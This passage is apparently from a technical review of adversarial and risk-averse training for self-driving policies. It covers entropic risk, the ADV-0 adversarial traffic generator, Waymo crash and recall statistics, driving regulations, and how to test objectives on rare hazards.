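The adversary that misjudges risk avoids most of the absurd attacks. It is less clear whether its crashes resemble real ones, since Liu and colleagues drew the boundaries by judgement and did not compare the crashes with accident records. They also chose $\eta$ instead of fitting it to drivers, and their value of 0.1 is strange. It gives a 1% chance of a crash a weight of 0.48% and a 50% chance a weight of only 0.18%, so the imagined driver worries less about the likelier crash. They argue that training is stable by assuming that the weight always rises with the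 probability, which is false when $\eta$ is 0.1.

The automated car in these tests did not learn from its encounters with the adversary. The adversary, which has its own goals and a specific human failing, could be used as a training opponent, but the experiment gives no evidence about the policy that would result.

### From a KL penalty to entropic risk

The trouble with quantal response was its starting point, in which every behaviour is equally likely. The obvious repair is to start from the behaviour model and multiply each probability by the same exponential weight:

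$$q^*(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{L(x)/\tau}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{L/\tau}\big]$$

where $L(x)$ is the ego vehicle's loss from behaviour $x$. This is exactly what a rational adversary does if it has to pay $\tau$ for each unit of KL divergence from the model. To see why, take logarithms and rearrange to get $L(x)=\tau\log\frac{q^*(x)}{p(x)}+\tau\log Z$. Substituting this into the adversary's objective, for any distribution $q$ it might choose, gives

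$$\mathbb{E}_q[L]-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\tau\log Z-\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The adversary's best choice is therefore $q=q^*$, and the best value it can achieve is

$$\rho_\tau(L)=\tau\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{L/\tau}\big]$$

This is the entropic risk of the loss. As with CVaR, the adversary no longer appears in the formula. A policy that minimises entropic risk under the behaviour model therefore has the same objective as one trained in a zero-sum game against an adversary with a KL penalty. Quantal response follows from the same derivation when $p$ is uniform.

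When the ego vehicle maintains speed and $\tau=20$, the hard cut-in rises from 0.1% to 12.9% of encounters. The probability of the stationary car stays at zero, as it does under a KL limit. The expected loss under these probabilities is 12.96, the adversary's penalty is 10.16, and the difference of 2.80 is the entropic risk.

| $\tau$ | Hard cut-ins if ego maintains speed | Maintain speed | Ease off | Brake hard |
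|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 0.22 | 1.02 | 10 |
| 20 | 12.9% | 2.80 | 1.03 | 10 |
| 10 | 95.6% | 31.4 | 1.06 | 10 |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 65.5 | 1.21 | 10 |
| 1 | over 99.9% | 93.1 | 13.1 | 10 |

Easing off has the lowest entropic risk for any $\tau$ between about 1.45 and 28. The wide range is partly due to the penalty. At $\tau=20$, the adversary departs from the model by a KL divergence of 0.51 if the car maintains speed, but by less than 0.001 if the car eases off, because the adversary then has little to gain. A fixed KL limit would let the adversary depart by the full limit in both cases.

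In the second column, halving $\tau$ from 20 to 10 takes the hard cut-in from an occasional event to one that happens in nearly every encounter. Doubling the loss from a crash would have the same effect. Entropic risk has no fixed limit on how much it can multiply a probability, whereas CVaR at level $\alpha$ never multiplies one by more than $1/\alpha$, however bad the outcome. With entropic risk, a designer who changes the crash penalty in the reward therefore also changes how hostile the traffic is, and has to choose $\tau$ again.

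Without discounting, entropic risk can be computed recursively, so unlike static CVaR it needs no extra variables in the state.

### How ADV-0 works

ADV-0, the system from *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, applies this idea to whole vehicle paths. Its target distribution is the traffic model's probability of a path multiplied by $e^{-J/\tau}$, where $J$ is the ego vehicle's return when a nearby car follows that path. The traffic model is a motion-forecasting network trained on Waymo recordings. ADV-0 keeps a frozen copy as the reference and trains a second copy, the generator, as the adversary. Training then goes as follows:

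1. The generator proposes 32 paths for one nearby car in a recorded scene.
2. ADV-0 estimates the ego vehicle's return for each path. It overlays the path on up to five of the ego vehicle's latest drives through the same scene and checks for collisions and progress, without running the simulator.
3. It picks one path with probability proportional to $e^{-\hat J/\tau}$, where $\hat J$ is the estimate. The traffic model's probability does not appear here because the proposals already reflect it.
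4. The ego vehicle drives the scene while the other car follows that path, and ordinary reinforcement learning updates the policy.
5. At set intervals, ADV-0 forms pairs of proposed paths and trains the generator to prefer the more damaging path of each pair.

Step 5 borrows a method from the training of language models. Computing the target distribution directly would require its normalising constant $Z$, a sum over every possible path. The ratio between two paths' probabilities does not involve $Z$, so ADV-0 trains on pairs, with the loss

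$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\tau\left[\log\frac{G_\psi(Y_w)}{G_{\mathrm{ref}}(Y_w)}-\log\frac{G_\psi(Y_l)}{G_{\mathrm{ref}}(Y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here $Y_w$ is the path with the lower estimated return for the ego vehicle, $Y_l$ is the other path, $G_\psi$ is the generator, $G_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Minimising the loss raises the probability of the more damaging path, $Y_w$, relative to the reference. The loss uses only pairs that differ clearly in both return and position, because the return estimates are rough.

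Rough estimates were good enough. In a check against 12,800 full simulations, they ordered 80% of clearly different pairs correctly. Replacing them with exact simulated returns during training lowered the final crash rate only from 24.0% to 23.7%.

### Where the practice departs from the theory

The policy in step 4 maximises its plain return, without the KL term from the theoretical game. Omitting the term is harmless for a given update because the other car's path is fixed before the drive starts. The KL term therefore depends only on the adversary, not on how the ego vehicle drives.

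Other approximations matter more. Step 5 shifts the generator towards damaging paths, and step 3 then favours damaging paths again. If the generator reached its target exactly and offered unlimited proposals, this second selection would halve the effective temperature and, in the cut-in example, raise hard cut-ins from 12.9% to 95.6%. Step 5 also always labels the more damaging path as the winner, so the loss keeps falling as the generator moves past its target. How far it moves depends on the number of updates as well as on $\tau$.

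By contrast, drawing only 32 proposals limits the adversary. If they are independent draws from the generator, the adversary can choose no path more than 32 times as often as the generator would produce it, whatever the temperature. CVaR with $\alpha=1/32$, or about 0.03, imposes the same cap. An adversary that always took the worst of 32 draws from the cut-in model would choose the hard cut-in in about 3.2% of encounters, and the policy would still ease off.

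In its temperature sweep, the ADV-0 paper reports that $\tau=0.1$ worked best. Temperatures near zero did worse, perhaps because the adversary overwhelmed the policy early on, and $\tau=5$ made the attacks too unfocused. A temperature of 0.1 is very low on ADV-0's reward scale, where a crash subtracts 10 points and also forfeits the reward for further progress. If one path lowers the ego vehicle's reward by one point more than another, the adversary is about 22,000 times as likely to choose it. The adversary therefore chooses almost fully rationally among the 32 paths, so most of its restraint must come from which paths the generator proposes.

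A test of the attacks is consistent with this reading. Paths chosen by the original traffic model's probabilities caused a policy trained on replayed traffic to crash in 12.5% of scenes. Picking the most damaging of 32 proposals from the same model raised that to 36.3%, and training the generator added only about four percentage points more.

### What training against ADV-0 achieved

The experiments used nine-second scenes from the Waymo recordings in the MetaDrive simulator, 400 for training and 100 for testing. The table gives the percentage of test drives that ended in a crash, averaged over six reinforcement-learning algorithms with five training runs each. CAT is an earlier system that picks the path most likely to hit the ego vehicle and never updates its generator. The experiments used SAGE, another generator of dangerous traffic, only for testing. The scripted attacker follows hand-written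 rules for cutting in or braking in front of the ego vehicle.

| Policy trained against | Replayed traffic | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Scripted attacks | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 27.1 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 24.0 |
| ADV-0 without step 5 | 16.7 | 31.7 | 29.9 | 27.0 | 23.9 | 25.8 |
| CAT | 18.3 | 33.2 | 31.3 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 27.9 |
| Scripted attacks | 20.1 | 33.1 | 31.1 | 31.2 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
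| Replayed traffic | 20.9 | 37.4 | 36.8 | 33.9 | 31.0 | 32.0 |

ADV-0's policies crashed least in every kind of traffic, including the attacks used to train CAT's policies. Their mean crash rate was also lower than CAT's under each of the six learning algorithms, which is stronger evidence than the overall average.

The benefit of training the generator is less certain. Step 5 lowered the mean crash rate by 1.8 points, but about half of that reduction came from TD3, whose rate fell from 31.4% to 25.5%. For two of the other algorithms, the rate changed by well under one point.

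TD3 also shows that a policy can crash more often when trained against an adversary that stops learning than when trained with no adversary. When the generator trained only once, against the initial policy, and then stayed fixed, the final policy crashed in 37.8% of drives, compared with 34.4% after training on replayed traffic with no adversary. The method of Nie and colleagues also freezes its adversary early, so it runs the same risk.

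ADV-0 also improved two existing planners that had learned by imitating recorded drivers. Their mean crash rates fell from 35.7% to 26.3% and from 39.6% to 30.5%. But the comparison planners received no further training, so some of the gain may come from the added reinforcement learning rather than the adversary.

All these policies still crash far too often for a real road, even in replayed traffic. The results rank training methods in a simulator and cover only hazards the generator can propose. A neural network rarely assigns a path a probability of exactly zero, but if it assigns a stationary car a probability of one in a million, that car will appear among the 32 proposals in about one scene in 31,000.

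### Risk aversion and limited rationality together

In ADV-0 one side is hostile and the other guards against it. A separate line of work gives every player both traits, so that each has its own goals, chooses imperfectly, and is wary of what the others might do. Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, call the result a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. With entropic risk and the logit form, player $i$'s strategy satisfies

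$$\pi_i^*=\arg\min_{\pi_i}\Big\{\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}^*}\big[e^{L_i(\pi_i,a_{-i})/\tau}\big]-\kappa H(\pi_i)\Big\}$$

The first term is the player's entropic risk, given the other players' strategies $\pi_{-i}^*$. In the second term, $H$ is entropy, which is highest for random choice, and $\kappa$ sets how erratic the player is. Each player in effect acts as if an adversary could distort the others' behaviour but incurred a penalty for doing so.

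The original motivation was computational, because finding a Nash equilibrium in a general-sum game can be intractable even with two players. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that their equilibrium is tractable in every finite game if the players are sufficiently risk-averse and erratic, and that how risk-averse and erratic they must be does not depend on the payoffs. They also found settings in the tractable range that reproduced people's average play to within 1% in 13 laboratory games. But they fitted those settings to each game separately, so the match shows that the model is flexible, not that it can predict behaviour in a new game, let alone in traffic.

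Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, extend the idea to games with too many states to list. They treat wariness about other players separately from wariness about chance events, because other players change their behaviour as they learn and the environment does not. They also prove that a small error in the estimated payoffs changes the equilibrium strategy only slightly. A Nash strategy can change abruptly after such an error, which is a serious weakness when a learned critic supplies the payoffs. On coordination benchmarks, which did not include driving, their agents did about as well as Nash-based ones with familiar partners and much better with unfamiliar ones.

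Quantal response assumes that mistakes become rarer as their consequences get worse. This is a flaw for driving, because a child who runs after a ball or an adult looking at a phone does not weigh the consequences in this way, and risk aversion does not fix it. In the pedestrian game, suppose the family has a temperature of 3. If the vehicle decelerates, crossing leaves the family 9 units worse off than waiting, and they cross by mistake 4.7% of the time. If the vehicle maintains speed, crossing leaves them 99 units worse off, and the probability falls to about five in a quadrillion. Maintaining speed is then safe in the model, and the vehicle's risk aversion has almost no effect at any reasonable $\tau$ because the probability of a collision is so small.

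If the family instead steps out once in a thousand encounters, whatever the vehicle does, a vehicle that minimises entropic risk at $\tau=10$ slows down, because it values decelerating at 9.0 and maintaining speed at only 6.6. A vehicle that maximises its average payoff would still maintain speed, which averages 9.9, compared with 9.0 for decelerating.

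## What rare hazards on real roads look like

The family that steps out once in a thousand encounters and the probabilities in the cut-in example are made up. Real frequencies have to come from crash reports, recall notices and accident investigations, which cover some hazards far better than others.

### What the crash counts contain

Few operators of automated cars publish the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, so most of the usable evidence concerns Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas, with about 183 injury crashes. The company estimates that human drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the same distance in the same areas, after adjusting for those that go unreported to police. The comparison excludes freeways.

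| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Miles per Waymo crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | 3.1 million |
| Secondary (follows an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | 12 million |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 18 million |
| Lateral, between vehicles | 68 | 12 | 23 million |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 30 million |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 34 million |
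| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 39 million |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 136 million |

An earlier peer-reviewed study of Waymo's first 56.7 million driverless miles found 96% fewer intersection crashes, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide an independent check in *Rise of the machines*. They read the crash descriptions that operators must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, and kept the crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. The researchers judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor in 54 of the 64, and in 28 it was standing still beforehand.

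*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers every US operator by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the driverless car was hit about eight times as often as it hit the other vehicle.

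Front-to-rear crashes are now Waymo's most common type of injury crash, and they have fallen less than any other type in the table. The choice of training objective matters here because a policy that brakes hard in every encounter would probably cause more of them. Waymo's current driving style has not obviously done so. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended its cars 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although the margin of error just includes no difference.

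### Five kinds of hazard

Crash types describe how vehicles collided, but a designer choosing a training objective also needs to know whether the behaviour model allowed for the event and whether another road user caused it. The crash descriptions are poor evidence on both questions, partly because the operators write them. Jang examined 512 crashes in which the operator had named a police agency on the form, and at least 237 of the written descriptions did not mention the police. The estimates below are therefore rough.

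Most injuries probably come from ordinary behaviour at an unlucky moment. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica. According to the federal investigators' preliminary report, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car in a queue and moved quickly into the road between that car and the one ahead. The Waymo car braked but hit her, causing minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) adds that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The girl's behaviour was ordinary, and the surroundings made it more likely than usual. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

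Drivers who follow too closely or brake late are an equally ordinary hazard. If all the front-to-rear crashes result from ordinary hazards, such hazards cause an injury crash at least once every 3.1 million miles. The rate can be no higher than one every 1.5 million miles, which is the rate for all of Waymo's injury crashes.

A second possibility is that the model included a behaviour but gave it too low a probability. Outsiders cannot confirm such a case, because operators do not publish the probabilities their models assign. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a possible example, in which a Waymo car obeyed a police officer directing traffic, something then briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes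 the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. The software may have put too low a probability on the hidden officer still wanting it to wait, but a lapse in perception would explain the crash equally well. Drivers who run red lights are a more familiar example. The rate of intersection crashes, one per 18 million miles, is a rough upper limit on how often these drivers hit a Waymo car and cause an injury.

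Behaviour that is absent from the data is even harder to count, because crash reports don't show what an operator's recordings contained. In 2023 a collision with another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the pedestrian and, according to Teoh and colleagues, probably made the injuries worse. Few traffic recordings can include a person entering the lane that way. The closest category in Waymo's figures is secondary crashes, at one per 12 million miles, but many of these may be chains of cars pushed into one another. Any estimate would also soon be out of date, because a hazard is no longer absent from the data once a fleet has recorded it.

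Recall notices give the best evidence on hazards with no opposing driver:

- In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards and at an angle, partly in the next lane. A second Waymo car hit the same pickup a few minutes later. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) explains that the software may wrongly predict the motion of a vehicle towed in this way.
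- In April 2026 an empty Waymo car on a 40 mph road detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The resulting recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covered 3,791 driving systems. As a stopgap, Waymo restricted where its cars could go when flooding was likely.
- On three days in April and May 2026, Waymo cars entered closed freeway construction zones 13 times. Some drove past ramp closure signs and others between cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes for the entries in May: the software failed to recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

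The towed pickup is a borderline case because the tow truck had a driver, who was wrongly going straight along a shared turn lane. Failed traffic signals belong here too. eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* mentions a San Francisco blackout during which Waymo's cars had to come off the road.

Injuries from these hazards appear rare, with two single-vehicle injury crashes in 271.3 million miles. That figure excludes dangerous errors that hurt nobody, as well as all freeway driving, where the construction-zone entries happened. Waymo does not give the freeway mileage needed to turn the 13 entries into a rate. Debris hazards are also largely uncounted, because Teoh and colleagues did not count running over small debris as a crash.

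The recalls show that such errors can continue after a repair. Waymo updated its software for construction zones in June, yet in November it issued another recall over closed freeway lanes, after California barred its cars from the state's freeways. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a December 2025 recall over cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations now under investigation happened after Waymo installed the remedy.

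None of these crash counts has a category for deliberate obstruction. Experiments and news reports show that it happens, but a person who blocks a car without touching it causes no crash to report, and Teoh and colleagues did not classify crashes by intent. If a driver braked sharply to make a robotaxi hit their car from behind, the result would look like an ordinary rear-end crash in the records. In about 50 million miles, Waymo cars ran into the vehicle in front in two of the two-vehicle crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, so at most two of those crashes could have been staged this way.

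### Why rarity hinders measurement and learning

If a hazard occurs independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of meeting it at least once in $m$ miles is

$$P=1-e^{-\lambda m}$$

Setting $P$ to 0.95 gives $m=-\ln(0.05)/\lambda$, or about $3/\lambda$, so a fleet has to drive about three times the average distance between events to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Measuring the rate takes much more driving. The relative error of a count of $k$ events is about $1.96/\sqrt{k}$ at 95% confidence, so estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 events.

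| Event | Average distance between events | Miles for a 95% chance of seeing one | Miles to measure the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo injury crash | 1.5 million | 4.5 million | 143 million |
| Waymo injury crash with a pedestrian | 39 million | 116 million | 3.7 billion |
| Human driver's involvement in a fatal crash | 45 million | 136 million | 4.4 billion |
| Hazard met once in a billion miles | 1 billion | 3 billion | 96 billion |

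Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles they studied, but a fleet that matched human drivers would have had only 1.1 on average over that distance, with a 33% chance of none. Waymo's record is therefore weak evidence about fatal crashes. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a lower national rate of about 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles, which would require even more driving to test.

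Small counts can also suggest a difference in the wrong direction. Waymo had three crashes with cyclists in the same 50 million miles. That was 19% above the human rate, but the margin of error ran from 62% below the human rate to more than three times that rate. Over 271.3 million miles, Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than the human benchmark. The two comparisons define crashes differently, but three crashes were too few to show whether Waymo's rate was above or below the human one.

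Failures also aren't independent when cars share software, because whatever one car misjudges, the next is likely to misjudge too, as happened with the towed pickup. If the thirteen entries into construction zones were independent, they would put the rate between about 0.5 and 1.7 times the estimate. If the entries on each of the three days count as one event, the range widens to between 0.2 and 2.9 times. After a software update, miles driven with the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one.

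A hazard that is rare for one fleet may be common across a country's traffic. Together, human drivers in the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied would have met a once-in-a-billion-miles hazard about once a week.

There may also be many such hazards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 of them and that a fleet meets each one once in a billion miles, so that together they occur once every million miles. After 271.3 million miles, the fleet has met about 24% of them. If the developer repairs all of these perfectly, the rest together still occur once every 1.3 million miles. Fixing hazards only after they occur is therefore slow when they differ from one another.

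Near misses would supply more events, but crash files don't contain them. Naturalistic studies, which record ordinary drivers over long periods, could provide some. Teoh and colleagues caution that such data are hard to obtain or cover only one time and place. Researchers would also have to show that the near misses resemble the crashes they stand in for.

Rarity also makes learning harder. Suppose a change to the policy gains one point of reward per mile but adds one fatal crash every 45 million miles. Training with crashes at their true frequency will favor the change unless the penalty per crash exceeds 45 million points.

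The policy may also never encounter the hazard during training. ADV-0's 400 training scenes of nine seconds each total one hour of driving, or 30 miles at 30 mph. A hazard that occurs once in 10 million miles has about a three-in-a-million chance of appearing in those scenes, unless the adversary creates it.

### Which hazards a developer must foresee

Standards and laws limit what a developer has to answer for, often to what is reasonably foreseeable. IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, sets out a minimum list of assumptions about how other road users may behave. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) uses the example of a pedestrian beside the road to raise the question of whether a human driver would allow for a sudden sideways jump into the lane, or only for what experience makes reasonable to expect.

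The assumptions have bounds that could serve as limits on a training adversary, but someone still has to choose the values. A companion document, IEEE (2024), describes ways to select them for a given scene and update them as the scene unfolds. The standard excludes errors of prediction and perception, and IEEE says that following it does not guarantee safety in every scenario. Because the standard concerns other road users, it is also of little use for floods or closed lanes.

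UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane keeping, is more specific about cut-ins. Provided that the other car's sideways movement has been visible for long enough, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of lane entry is more than

$$\frac{v_{\mathrm{rel}}}{2\times 6\ \mathrm{m/s^2}}+0.35\ \mathrm{s}$$

where $v_{\mathrm{rel}}$ is the closing speed. The first term is the time to collision at which braking at 6 m/s² only just prevents contact, and the second allows for a short delay. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. The rule does not demand that the car avoid a crash when the gap is smaller. A hard cut-in can therefore be physically possible, and even familiar, and still fall outside this duty.

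In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must present a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe enough. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The guidance favours no particular way of making this comparison and leaves manufacturers to explain theirs.

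That comparison covers more hazards than a list of other people's likely movements would. A careful driver would not carry on into deep water or set off past a school bus with its lights flashing, so a developer could hardly dismiss either hazard just because it involves no hostile or careless opponent. The comparison also eases the demands on developers somewhat, since even a careful driver cannot avoid every crash. But the guidance sets no numerical threshold for how rare a hazard must be before a developer may ignore it.

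In the United States, rarity has not always excused a failure either. Waymo described the towed pickup's configuration as "exceptionally rare", and both collisions were minor, but it still filed a recall after repeated discussions with NHTSA. By then it had already updated the software in all 444 affected vehicles.

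## Testing which objective covers rare hazards

No published experiment seems to have trained the same driving policy with minimax, CVaR and distributionally robust objectives and compared the results on rare hazards. Most studies compare one of these objectives with ordinary training or combine several in one system. Nie and colleagues, for example, use a zero-sum adversary to generate traffic, then train the planner with extra weight on the attacks where its regret is largest. Regret is the score of a frozen reference planner minus the new planner's score under the same attack, so a crash that neither planner can avoid adds little. Comparing the finished planner with an ordinary one cannot show whether any improvement came from the adversary or the extra weight on high-regret attacks.

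Pan and colleagues came closer to separating the two in 2019 by testing their risk term with and without an adversary. However, that term measured disagreement between value estimates, not the tail of the returns.

### Setting up a fair comparison

A fair test would train the same network on the same reward in the same simulator and change only the objective. Matching the number of training steps does not guarantee equal computing time. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* reports that a million simulator steps on the same two GPUs took 4.0 hours with CAT and 5.9 hours with ADV-0, so equal steps gave ADV-0 almost 50% more computing time. Some methods also learn in fewer steps. Mei and colleagues report that their whole framework, which favours scenes a good driver could survive and matches them to the policy's current ability, saved up to 40.6%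 of training steps. Reporting results at several points in training, by both steps and hours, would help show whether a method produces a better policy or only learns faster.

The test needs two control policies, both trained to maximize average return. The first trains in ordinary traffic. The second trains on staged hazards, weighted to match their true frequencies, so it gets extra practice with hazards while keeping the same objective. If the second control does as well as a minimax policy, the extra practice explains the minimax policy's advantage over the first control.

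The designer should withhold a whole type of hazard, such as a car standing across the lane, from the training scenes, the adversary's permitted behaviours and the data behind the behaviour model. Holding out individual scenes is not enough, because a policy that has seen a thousand hard cut-ins has already trained on that hazard, even if the next one is new. The behaviour model's data is easy to overlook. ADV-0's generator started from a public checkpoint for the same Waymo dataset that supplied its test scenes, so a strict test would check that the checkpoint had not been trained on those scenes.

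The designer can also test the 1/α rule by withholding only part of a hazard. If the designer deletes 99% of the hard cut-ins before fitting the behaviour model, the model will underestimate their frequency by a factor of about 100. Under the rule, CVaR's guarantee should still hold at α = 0.01 but not at α = 0.1.

Some staged hazards will be impossible to survive. Mei and colleagues test candidate scenes on a rule-based expert driver that has perfect perception and knows where the other cars will go. A scene passes if the expert avoids a collision and completes enough of the route, and they train their scene generator to prefer scenes that pass. The same check would be useful in testing, although it can be wrong. The expert may escape a crash that no ordinary driver could, because it knows what the other cars will do, or it may miss an escape that a better driver would find, because it is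 limited to its rules. Testers should therefore report scenes that fail the check separately rather than discard them.

Each method also has a strength setting, such as α for CVaR, the radius of an uncertainty set or the temperature of a KL penalty, and these settings have no common scale. In the cut-in example, each of the three methods can produce a car that maintains speed, eases off or brakes hard, depending on its setting, so comparing them at one setting each could make any of them look safest. The designer should train each method at several strengths, plot crash rate against progress, and compare methods where progress is equal. If the designer wants a single setting per method, they should choose it using a separate group of hazards, not the final test.

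Tests need more than one measure of progress. When ADV-0 retrained an existing planner called PlanTF, the average collision penalty on its chosen paths fell from 2.85 to 0.89 and its reward for forward progress rose from 14.2 to 16.5. But its penalty for departing from a target speed of 10 metres per second rose from 0.54 to 0.64, which the paper attributes to more conservative speeds. Measuring stalls, travel time and collisions from behind would help detect excess caution that a crash rate misses.

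### Counting rare crashes

The usual margin of error fails when crashes are rare. If a policy crashes twice in 1,000 drives, the textbook formula gives a 95% interval of 0.2% plus or minus 0.28%, which includes negative crash rates. An exact binomial interval runs from 0.02% to 0.72%. After $n$ drives without a crash, the textbook interval has no width at all, while the exact 95% upper limit is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

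A policy that survives 100 test scenes could therefore still crash in 3% of such scenes.

Telling two safe policies apart takes far more driving. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between crash rates of 0.1% and 0.2%, each policy needs about 23,500 drives. Staging the hazards reduces this enormously, because the crash rate per mile is a sum over types of hazard:

$$\text{crash rate}=\sum_h f_h\,c_h$$

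Here $f_h$ is how often the car meets hazard $h$ per mile, and $c_h$ is the probability that the policy crashes when it does. A simulator can estimate $c_h$ by staging the hazard repeatedly. If one policy crashes in 5% of hard cut-ins and another in 20%, about 75 staged encounters per policy are enough to detect the difference.

The frequencies $f_h$ have to be estimated from real roads, and the estimates are very uncertain. But if one policy has a lower $c_h$ for every hazard, it is safer whatever the frequencies are. The frequencies matter only when each policy handles some hazard better than the other does, and then the test should report how large $f_h$ would have to be to reverse the ranking.

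More test drives cannot remove the variation between training runs. Suppose five runs of a method have crash rates with a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, which is about the average standard deviation for ADV-0's policies. The 95% interval for the method's mean crash rate is then about plus or minus 3 points, even if each policy drives a million test scenes. Running every policy through the same scenes helps reduce the noise from the choice of scenes, because the comparison then depends only on scenes where one policy crashes and another does not.

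### A hazard with too little data

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (October 2026) contains the closest existing test of CVaR against a method that also accounts for uncertainty in its model. In this small driving task, a car has to reach a target cell on a map. The short route crosses three hazard cells and crashes in about 27% of drives, which implies a crash probability of about 10% per cell if all three are alike. A longer detour is safe but has a lower average reward.

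The agents plan from a fixed dataset that covers the ordinary cells well but contains only $k$ visits to each hazard cell. One agent estimates each cell's crash probability from the recorded frequency and maximises average reward, and it always takes the short route. Another uses the same estimates but minimises CVaR. It drives into the hazard whenever the data contain no crash, because the estimated crash probability is then zero and the estimated tail includes no crashes. With five visits to each cell, about 21% of datasets would contain no crash.

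The third agent minimises CVaR over a credal set, a set of probability distributions that fit the data reasonably well. If a cell has had $k$ visits and no crashes, a crash probability of $p$ would produce that record with probability $(1-p)^k$. The set includes every $p$ for which this likelihood is at least a chosen fraction of the maximum. With a fraction of 0.05, the upper limit is again about $3/k$. This agent never crashed at any value of $k$. It avoided the hazard at first because there was too little data about it, and later because the data showed that the risk was high.

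The same method changes the policy's choice in the cut-in example. Suppose the behaviour model comes from 1,000 recorded encounters, none of them with a stationary car, so the set includes probabilities of up to 0.3% for that event. If the other estimates stay fixed, the CVaR of easing off at α = 0.01 rises from 2.9 to 20.6, and the policy brakes hard instead. After about 2,500 encounters without a stationary car, it eases off again.

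The two risk-averse agents differ only in the set, so the experiment isolates its benefit well. But it understates the drawbacks of caution, because the rarely visited cells were exactly the dangerous ones. An agent that avoided all unfamiliar places would also have had no crashes. On real roads most unfamiliar situations are harmless, so a fair version of the task would include rarely visited cells that are safe. The task also has no other road users and no neural network driving policy. The agent knows in advance that a crash is possible in a hazard cell, so the results are evidence about underestimated hazards but not about hazards that nobody listed.

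### Risky scenes from real recordings

Generated hazards may resemble the ones an adversary was trained to create. The ADV-0 paper therefore also tested its policies on risky scenes from 500 additional Waymo recordings. These scenes had a time to collision below 0.4 seconds, two road users crossing the same spot less than a second apart, harsh braking or jerky movement, or unusual patterns of movement.

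A near miss here means coming within one second or half a metre of a collision without having one. The other cars followed standard rules for keeping their distance and changing lanes in reactive traffic, and repeated their recorded movements in replayed traffic.

| Policy trained against | Near misses, reactive traffic | Near misses, replayed traffic | Shortest time to collision, reactive traffic | Time when only braking above 6 m/s² would avoid a crash, reactive traffic |
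|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-0 | 63.45% | 60.97% | 0.99 s | 33.7% |
| Scripted attacks | 74.46% | 68.82% | 0.86 s | 48.8% |
| CAT | 83.04% | 75.36% | 0.83 s | 44.8% |
| Replayed traffic | 89.53% | 85.13% | 0.59 s | 69.7% |

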